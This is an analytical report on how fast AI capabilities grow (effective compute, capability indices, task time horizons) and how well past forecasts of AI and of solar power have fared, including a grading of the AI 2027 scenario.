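If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, effective compute grows:

5 × 3 = 15× a year

Effective compute counts algorithmic improvements as well as added compute. If it grows tenfold about every ten months, then under the 2020 scaling law the loss would fall by about 13% a year, compared with 8% from the added compute alone.

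The 3× yearly improvement in methods is much less certain than the 5× yearly growth in compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put the improvement at roughly 2× to 6× a year, which would mean effective compute growing 10× to 30× a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the rate of improvement from the length of software tasks that models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures how much scores on many benchmarks rose with compute among models built the same way, then attributes the rest of the progress to better methods.

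| Estimate | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9× | 3× to 40× |

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that they are independent, and they may not be. The 2024 study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to reproduce this gain by removing modern improvements from a small transformer. The improvements it tested accounted for less than 10×, and it estimated that others described in the literature added less than another 10×.

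Their explanation is that some improvements help more at larger scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, was about 8× at one level of loss and 29× at a lower level, which takes more compute to reach. By their extrapolation, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla recipe together account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. But they extrapolated far beyond their largest transformer, which had only 29 million parameters. If they are right, some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from growth in compute, and slower growth in compute would slow that progress too.

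### A linear index and an exponential one

A single benchmark is a poor measure of long-run progress because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho and colleagues describe the method, which models the score on each benchmark as:

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. *σ* is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and *α* sets how steeply the score rises. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers fitted *C*, *D* and *α* to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using release dates or training compute. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

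The best score on this index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. It went from 137 for o1-mini to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Models without reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year.

Ho and colleagues found that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute when the method stays the same. Converted to the published index, their central estimate implies that ten times more compute adds about 9 points, or eight months of progress at the recent pace. Their estimates for different model families range from about 7 to 11 points.

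Gains are less regular across individual models. Llama 3.1 scores 115 with 8 billion parameters, 125 with 70 billion and 129 with 405 billion. Going from the smallest model to the middle one took nearly nine times more compute and added 10 points, while going from the middle one to the largest took six times more and added less than 4. Meta trained all three on about the same amount of text, which was far too much for the smallest under the Chinchilla recipe, so the first increase in size also brought the ratio of data to parameters closer to that recipe.

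GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4 and scored 11 points higher. It came out two years later, so better methods probably explain some of the gain. GPT-5 then scored 12 points above GPT-4.5, despite a smaller training run.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024.

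So one measure grows linearly and the other exponentially, although both describe much the same progress. Ho and colleagues found that the two are closely related (R² = 0.85), with the time horizon in minutes given by:

time horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 | 7 minutes |
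| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |

Each extra point on the index corresponds to a time horizon about 17% longer, so steady gains in points mean exponential growth in hours. When Epoch AI compares the two measures, it takes the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns the exponential into roughly a straight line.

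Whether AI ability grows exponentially depends on the measure. Even within the ECI formula, a steady rise in capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a constant factor each year, so capability grows linearly while the odds grow exponentially. The choice of measure also matters for exponential growth bias, because extending a trend on the ECI takes only a straight line, while extending one in hours requires compounding.

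Hours are easier to interpret than index points, but the time horizon has its own limits:

- It covers software tasks, so it may not carry over to other work.
- It depends on the success rate. A model's horizon at 80% reliability is shorter than at 50%.
- It requires tasks that the best models often fail. Once a model can do nearly everything in the set, its horizon is hard to estimate.
- It has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues note that a system able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon without being arbitrarily capable. To get there, the time horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point.

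The ECI also reduces ability to one number, although some models are better at coding and others at interpreting images. Any errors in the benchmarks affect it too.

### What a compute slowdown would do

By comparing different sizes of Llama 3.1 and of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that the time horizon grows roughly as training compute to the power of 0.454. Ten times more compute therefore makes it about 2.8 times as long. The central estimate from Ho and colleagues implies about 4.2 times. With effective compute growing 15× a year, the lower estimate implies that the time horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's long-run trend.

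To forecast the effect of a slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues assumed that algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, so slower growth in compute for experiments and training also slows algorithmic progress. In their model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of all research compute, with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute growth fell from 5× to 2.5× a year, the time horizon's doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about a year.

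One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, an AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

These dates are illustrative, and the evidence behind them is thin. It comes from two model families, and the researchers inferred many of the time horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them. Returns also appeared to fall at larger scale. When the researchers allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

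The delays could also be much shorter. The model assumes that AI systems can't speed up AI research without more compute. Kwa and colleagues, however, expect AI to automate a substantial part of that research once time horizons reach tens of hours, which would let AI complete month-long tasks sooner. They also expect developers to respond to limits on compute by investing more in algorithms, which would offset part of the slowdown. Adding human researchers to the model as an input makes little difference, since halving compute growth would still cut growth in the time horizon by about 45%.

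## Have forecasts of AI capabilities been too low?

Forecasts of AI capabilities are harder to score than forecasts of training compute, because somebody has to decide what counts as success. Where the outcome is clear enough to judge, forecasters have made large errors in both directions. The founders of the field were decades too optimistic, while forecasters in 2021 and 2022 expected much too little of language models.

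### Predictions from the first decades

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had written some of the first programs that solved problems by searching through possible steps. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so the chess prediction took about four times as long to come true as Simon expected. It is less clear when the theorem prediction came true. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but mathematicians could reasonably disagree about whether that theorem was important.

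Simon went further in 1965, writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man could do. Marvin Minsky, who co-organised the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation. All of these dates passed without anything close to human-level AI, even on a generous reading of "a generation".

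Training compute barely grew over much of this period, and GPT-3 later used over 14 orders of magnitude more than any pre-1987 system in Epoch AI's table. Simon's programs followed written rules instead of learning from data, so he wasn't counting on more training compute. But if general ability required as much compute as GPT-3 used, nobody could have met his deadline.

Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They found that experts contradicted one another, and that the experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had failed. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the comparison with non-experts was wrong because of a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. So the study isn't good evidence that AI researchers know no more than anyone else about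 when AI will arrive.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, points out that the predictions differ by a century or so, which means many of them must be inaccurate. Apart from the very oldest, older and newer predictions have fairly similar distributions. AI Impacts takes this as weak evidence that forecasters don't respond much to new information.

However, every error found so far in a collection like this must be an overestimate, even if forecasters typically underestimate progress. A prediction that human-level AI would arrive by 1985 failed when 1985 ended, but a prediction that it will arrive in 2100 can't be shown to be too late until human-level AI arrives. The famous examples also became famous because they were so wrong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases in detail,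 including the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, but five famous cases can't show how often predictions fail.

### Steinhardt's contest

Benchmark forecasts are easier to score because they have a date and a number. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. The results for June 2022 were:

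| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges the forecasters had considered 90% likely. The best score on MATH was 6.9% in August 2021. They expected it to rise by about 6 points, but it rose by 43. They hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025.

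These forecasters expected roughly exponential rather than linear growth. They predicted that the best MATH score would rise from 12.7% in 2022 to 21%, 31% and 52% in the following years, or by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 each year. They missed a sudden jump. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, raised the record from about 7% to 50% on the day the 2022 question resolved. If the question had closed a day earlier, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high.

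The MMLU result came from DeepMind's Chinchilla, which gained about 7 points from its better balance of model size and data. Without that gain, the forecast would have been only about 3 points too low. Most of the error therefore came from missing an improvement in method, and a perfect forecast of training compute wouldn't have prevented it.

The forecasters had limited incentives, with prizes of about $80 per person for each benchmark, and the platform restricted how wide a range they could enter on some questions. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, around $2,500 for a separate forecast without that restriction. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026. Steinhardt had found the original forecast of 52% by 2025 surprisingly high.

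Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, before Hypermind's second round closed. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with several others. The best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the best MMLU score was GPT-4's 86.4%, somewhat above his median for that benchmark. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters still underestimated progress on MMLU. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing methods should already give 74.2%.

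Some forecasters had therefore corrected for the 2022 surprise and others hadn't. Steinhardt's good result rests on only two questions, as he acknowledges. He also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons, and attributes about 11 points of the gain on MATH to GPT-4's larger size, larger dataset and better balance between the two, and 8 to training on solutions written out step by step. He subtracts a point because GPT-4 had less training specific to mathematics. He had foreseen most of these improvements but had forgotten that new models would also train on more data.

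The MATH score also depended on the contest's rules. The paper that reported the 69.6% result also reported a further gain of about 10 points, but the contest didn't count it because the researchers had trained on data the rules didn't allow. Soon afterwards, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%, and readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether that should count.

Barnett (2021) had asked a similar question on Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, with a deadline of January 2025. The best score by then was 94.8%, far above the 52% that the 2021 contest had predicted for six months after that deadline. The page shows a community forecast of 95%, but this isn't evidence of foresight, because people could probably update their forecasts until the question closed.

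### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

In the tournament where participants underestimated training costs, they also forecast AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
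|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single outcome that was given a 9% probability doesn't show that a forecast was bad, since such outcomes should happen 9% of the time, but four unlikely outcomes are stronger evidence. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The questions clearly weren't independent, because better language models help with all of them. But however closely the questions were related, the superforecasters' probabilities implied at most a 2.3% chance of all four outcomes. The superforecasters either expected much slower progress or were far too confident.

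Out-of-date information may partly explain why the superforecasters did worse than the experts. Steinhardt notes that in the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva had raised the record to 50% at about that time, and the experts were more likely to have heard about it. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts but remained below the experts, whose median for 2024 was 80%.

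The superforecasters' low expectations for AI didn't reflect a general lack of skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which covered topics such as climate and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The questions favored this rule, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen.

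Accuracy on these questions was also not correlated with any particular view of long-term risk. The experts' advantage on four AI questions is therefore weak evidence that they are right about the distant future, where the groups also disagree. For example, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence by 2030, while superforecasters gave 1%.

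The Institute has since begun to survey a standing panel of experts about AI. The panel forecast that the best score in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, would be 14%. Models have already reached 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets. This looks like another underestimate, though its size depends on which problems are counted.

### A survey for 2025

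A well-informed group did much better with forecasts made around the end of 2024. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast several measures for the end of 2025. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. The table's last column compares the actual gain with the median forecaster's expected gain.

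| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain / expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |

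For MATH in 2022, the same ratio was about 7.5. The errors in this survey were far smaller, and one was an overestimate.

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%. People who answered after the announcement had a much easier FrontierMath question. On SWE-bench, the overestimate is larger if o3's score is the starting point, because the actual gain was then only 56% of the expected gain.

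Some respondents had expected SWE-bench scores to approach 90% because developers were working hard to improve them and scores tend to rise quickly through the middle of a benchmark's range. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and was somewhat puzzled that scores hadn't risen further. By contrast, some people thought developers would avoid reporting high Cybench scores because they would draw attention to their models' hacking ability.

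Two of the results are somewhat uncertain. The RE-Bench figure comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and newer models might have scored higher. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, which turned a fairly small forecast error into a larger one.

The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast of training compute had been close, came third in the survey overall but forecast about $17 billion. But respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

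Forecasts of risk were also mixed. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and both rose. The ratings depended on OpenAI's judgement as well as its models' abilities, and some respondents thought the company would be reluctant to report higher risk.

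The people who took this survey weren't typical. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts suggest that people who expect fast progress can be about right a year ahead, but are little guide to what the average researcher or superforecaster would have predicted. Respondents who expected such machines later did slightly better on the questions, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

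Cotra also scored her 2026 forecasts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). By early March, her January forecast of the length of software task that models could complete half the time already seemed to her clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought this was wrong, but she found the case more ambiguous when she looked into it.

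### Grading AI 2027

The best-known recent forecast that overestimated the pace of AI progress is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It describes AI systems automating AI research and becoming far more capable than people during 2027. It includes many dated predictions, so the group could compare those for the first year with what happened.

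The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The largest benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

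The 65% is an average over categories, chosen because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned compute. If each prediction counts equally instead, the mean is 75% and the median 84%.

The figure for software task length is even more sensitive to such choices. Progress was 104% as fast as in a central version of the forecast's model, but only 66% as fast as in the graph originally published, which contained an error. The corrected comparison is a fairer test of the model, but readers saw the published graph, which predicted faster progress than occurred.

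The scenario was also not exactly a median forecast. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland expected AI that outperforms the best human programmers in 2030, although the group's model gave December 2028. So the scenario could prove too fast even if Lifland's personal forecast was right.

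Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90% of the predicted pace, but it also changed what it counted. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the compute predictions for late 2025, so the higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up.

Some of the scenario's political and social predictions were clearly wrong by then. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives priority to acquiring compute by mid-2026, and the authors think they would have heard if this had happened. The survey measure they had chosen for public attention to AI hadn't risen at all, which they call their biggest predictive error. But their prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones was close to their current estimate of seven months.

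If progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. So an error in pace that looks large in the grading would delay the outcome by only a year or two. But this assumes that the later parts of the scenario are wrong only about speed, and the first year's results can't test that.

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021), got a good deal right. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of its errors. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. But the increase in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted didn't appear. The blog's author also worked on AI 2027, so this isn't an independent assessment.

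### Larger sets of forecasts

Most of the cases so far involve a few questions that attracted attention, and larger sets of questions give a less one-sided result. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed forecasts that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By the time of the analysis, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other indicators, such as the number of research papers. An earlier analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI found weak evidence that forecasters had expected too much.

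AI researchers also did reasonably well in a 2016 survey that asked when AI would reach various milestones. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, which is the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so the researchers did only slightly better than if they had always answered 50%. But their score would have been worse if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times later (0.26) or 1.5 times sooner (0.29), so their forecasts for these milestones weren't consistently too early or too late.

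The Metaculus community's expected date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026. This suggests that some earlier forecasts were too early, but it doesn't prove it, because the question is still open and forecasters could be overcorrecting. The definition also requires a single system to pass several tests, including a form of Turing test and an old Atari game, so the date may depend partly on whether anyone tests such a system on the game.

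### Are the resolved questions a fair sample?

Researchers like benchmarks that current models fail but later models might pass, because a test on which scores stay near zero for years is little use for measuring progress. If forecasting questions disproportionately use benchmarks whose scores are about to rise, forecasters will seem to underestimate progress in general. No study seems to have compared the benchmarks that became forecasting questions with the rest.

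Nobody seems to have chosen MATH because a breakthrough looked close, so it doesn't fit this explanation very well. Its creators reported on its release that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. At least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was far beyond what models could do. Once it existed, though, developers could train models specifically to do well on it, as Google did with Minerva.

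A low starting score also limits how far a forecast can be too high. When the record was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most about 6 points too high, because a record can't fall, but as much as 87 points too low. Near the top of the scale the limits reverse, so after o3, a SWE-bench forecast of 88% could be 16 points too high but only 12 points too low. The largest errors fit this pattern. Forecasts were far too low on MATH, which started near zero, and too high on SWE-bench, which started above 70%. Averaging errors in points therefore gives too much weight to surprises on new benchmarks.

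Timing creates a further bias, because a question about whether something will happen by a given year can resolve early only if it happens. The olympiad question resolved in July 2025 because AI systems reached gold level. Without that result it would still be open, and the superforecasters' low probability wouldn't yet count in their favour. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. Cotra's review has the same problem, because a prediction that AI won't do something in 2026 can be proved wrong in August but not confirmed until the end of December.

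The evidence also overlaps. MATH and MMLU appear in Steinhardt's contest, on Metaculus and in the tournament, and the same few models set the records that surprised all three groups of forecasters. Counting each group as a separate confirmation would exaggerate how often people have underestimated AI.

### What pattern remains

These biases are unlikely to explain the underestimates of 2021 and 2022. By June 2022 the best MATH score had already passed Samotsvety's central forecast for 2026, and the tournament's questions about benchmark scores resolved on fixed dates, so early resolution can't account for those misses. Experienced forecasters without special knowledge of AI expected too little from language models in those years, and so did experts, to a lesser extent. It is less clear that either group still does. Among people who followed AI closely in 2025, the median benchmark forecasts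 were about right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one, and AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred.

Forecasts of benchmark scores are also a poor test of whether people underestimate exponential growth, since a score can't keep multiplying once it approaches 100%. Revenue and task length are better tests because neither has such a limit. The 2025 survey's revenue forecast was too low by almost half, and Cotra's forecast of task length proved too low within two months. But AI 2027's revenue prediction was close, and its published graph of task length was too steep.

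Even the revenue error seems to have come from too low a growth factor and too low a starting figure, rather than from misjudging how growth compounds over many years. Many respondents expected revenue to grow 2× or 3× in the year, but it grew about 4.8×, from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Most capability forecasts that have resolved so far looked only one to three years ahead. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts, which gives an error in compounding much more time to show.

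## Are exponential trends underestimated in other technologies?

Other technologies have much longer forecasting records than AI, so they are a better test of whether people systematically underestimate exponential trends. The most famous underestimates are of solar power, but across many technologies costs have followed their past trends without consistently falling faster, and some long trends have stopped.

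### Two decades of solar outlooks

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy countries, publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. It includes scenarios for how much solar capacity the world will install.

| Edition of the Outlook | Projected solar additions | Actual additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2010 | 1 to 5 GW in 2015 | 50 GW in 2015 |
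| 2015 | about 34 GW a year on average | 50 GW in 2015, 109 GW in 2019 |
| 2018 | a decline to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 109 GW in 2019, 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2025, current policies only | about 540 GW a year to 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |

In 2025 the world installed nearly seven times as much solar capacity as the 2018 edition had projected for 2035. The 2018 projection comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), and the 2025 total from its *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The projections from the earliest editions come from Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), and the 2015 projection from Breyer's *Why does the IEA keep underestimating solar and wind?* (2015). Both of these articles appeared on a site run by Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, but the trade press describes the same pattern.

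In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey describes how the IEA repeated the error. Each year it raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then kept future additions roughly constant. Because constant additions make total capacity grow linearly, the IEA's scenarios kept missing the exponential growth.

The IEA says critics have misread its scenarios. In its answers to common questions about *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), it states that the Outlook "is not, and has never been, a forecast". Its Stated Policies Scenario shows the consequences of policies that governments have adopted or announced with detailed measures. Governments later adopted new policies, which created demand and helped lower costs. The IEA's main example is China, which greatly strengthened its solar targets after 2007.

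This is a fair defence of the early editions, which couldn't include policies that didn't exist yet, but it is less convincing for the later ones. Additions can grow even under fixed policies, because more people will buy solar panels if the panels keep getting cheaper. The IEA has also encouraged people to treat the Outlook as a guide to the future. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) quotes the IEA's description of the Outlook as the world's most authoritative source of energy-market "analysis and projections".

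This defence doesn't apply to the IEA's explicit forecasts. PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records* (2021) reports that in 2020 the IEA expected solar additions to fall from 109 GW to just over 90 GW that year, but the outcome was significantly higher. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that within a year the IEA raised its forecast of wind and solar growth in 2021 by nearly 40%. It had overestimated the damage the pandemic would do. These errors are much smaller than those in the Outlook, partly because the forecasts looked only a year or two ahead.

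In its newest forecasts, the IEA again expects annual solar additions to stay flat. In October 2025 it expected about 3,600 GW of new solar capacity from 2025 to 2030, according to pv magazine USA's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). A year later it expected the same amount from 2026 to 2031, according to Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026). That averages 600 GW a year, almost exactly the amount added in 2025.

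This time a flat forecast might be about right. Additions grew about 28% a year on average between 2015 and 2025, but only about 12% in 2025, from about 540 GW in 2024. At 12% annual growth, the world would install about 5,500 GW from 2026 to 2031, compared with about 9,500 GW at 28%.

Extending the exponential trend in solar power hasn't worked well either. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) noted that a simple extrapolation had solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027. That was far too high, because solar supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025, and electricity is only part of energy use. The paper contrasted this extrapolation with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar panels would generate 16% of electricity in 2050. That scenario now looks too low, since solar output more than doubled between 2022 and 2025 and one more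 doubling would bring its share close to 16%.

### Solar costs in energy models

Forecasts of solar costs were also too pessimistic. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections by nine teams whose models inform climate policy. On average, the teams projected that the cost of installing solar power would fall 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020. None projected a fall of 6% or more a year, but costs actually fell 15% a year. Over the ten years, costs fell by about 80%, compared with the 23% implied by the average projection.

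Way and colleagues attribute much of this to limits that the modellers imposed. Many models include a floor below which the cost of solar power can never fall, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below these floors. Many also limit how fast solar power can spread. Without such limits, falling costs and rising installations would reinforce each other until the modelled growth became impossibly fast. But the modellers had little evidence about where to set the limits, and the limits always made solar power look worse.

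The modelling teams, like the IEA, call their results projections rather than forecasts. Their projections were more accurate for established technologies such as fossil fuels. This suggests that the errors came from how they treated fast-growing technologies, but it doesn't show that the modellers shared the bias found in laboratory experiments.

### Two laws of falling costs

Solar power is one technology, and people discuss it partly because the forecasts were so bad. A broader test comes from Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, who collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They compared several proposed laws, including a generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

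cost = *a* × e^(−*mt*)

Here *t* is time in years and *m* is the rate of decline. The main alternative was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production. It relates cost to *x*, the total number of units ever produced:

cost = *b* × *x*^(−*w*)

With *w* = 0.32, for example, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by about 20%. People often take Wright's law to mean that manufacturers learn by making things, while in Moore's law, progress depends only on time.

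The researchers tested each law by hindcasting. They fitted it to the data up to some past year, forecast the later years, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law did almost as well. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

The two laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. If *x* grows in proportion to e^(*gt*), then *x*^(−*w*) falls in proportion to e^(−*wgt*), which is Moore's law with *m* = *wg*. The laws give different forecasts only when production growth changes. If growth slows, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate.

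Wright's law also has the practical disadvantage that it requires a forecast of production. The hindcasts used the actual production figures for the years being forecast. Anyone who had used Wright's law with the IEA's solar scenarios, which were too low, would have predicted costs that were too high, even if the law was exactly right.

Nagy and colleagues measured how large forecast errors were, not whether they were mostly too high or too low. Their solar forecast shows how quickly uncertainty grows. Using data up to 2009, they predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

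### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond developed a model that predicts how large such errors should be. Let *y* be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift *μ*, plus a random shock *n*:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

If costs are falling, *μ* is negative. For solar panels it was about −0.10, a fall of roughly 10% a year. Without the shocks, the model would be Moore's law. Each shock permanently shifts the path, so *y* follows a random walk. If a shortage of materials raises the cost by 15% one year, the model predicts that the cost will resume falling from the new level rather than return to its old trend line.

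To forecast *τ* years ahead, the researchers start from the latest cost and extend the average yearly change over the past *m* years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and if each has variance *K*², they add *K*²*τ* to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong because it comes from only *m* noisy changes. Its variance is *K*²/*m*, and the mistake repeats every year, so it adds *K*²*τ*²/*m*. In total:

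variance of the error = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

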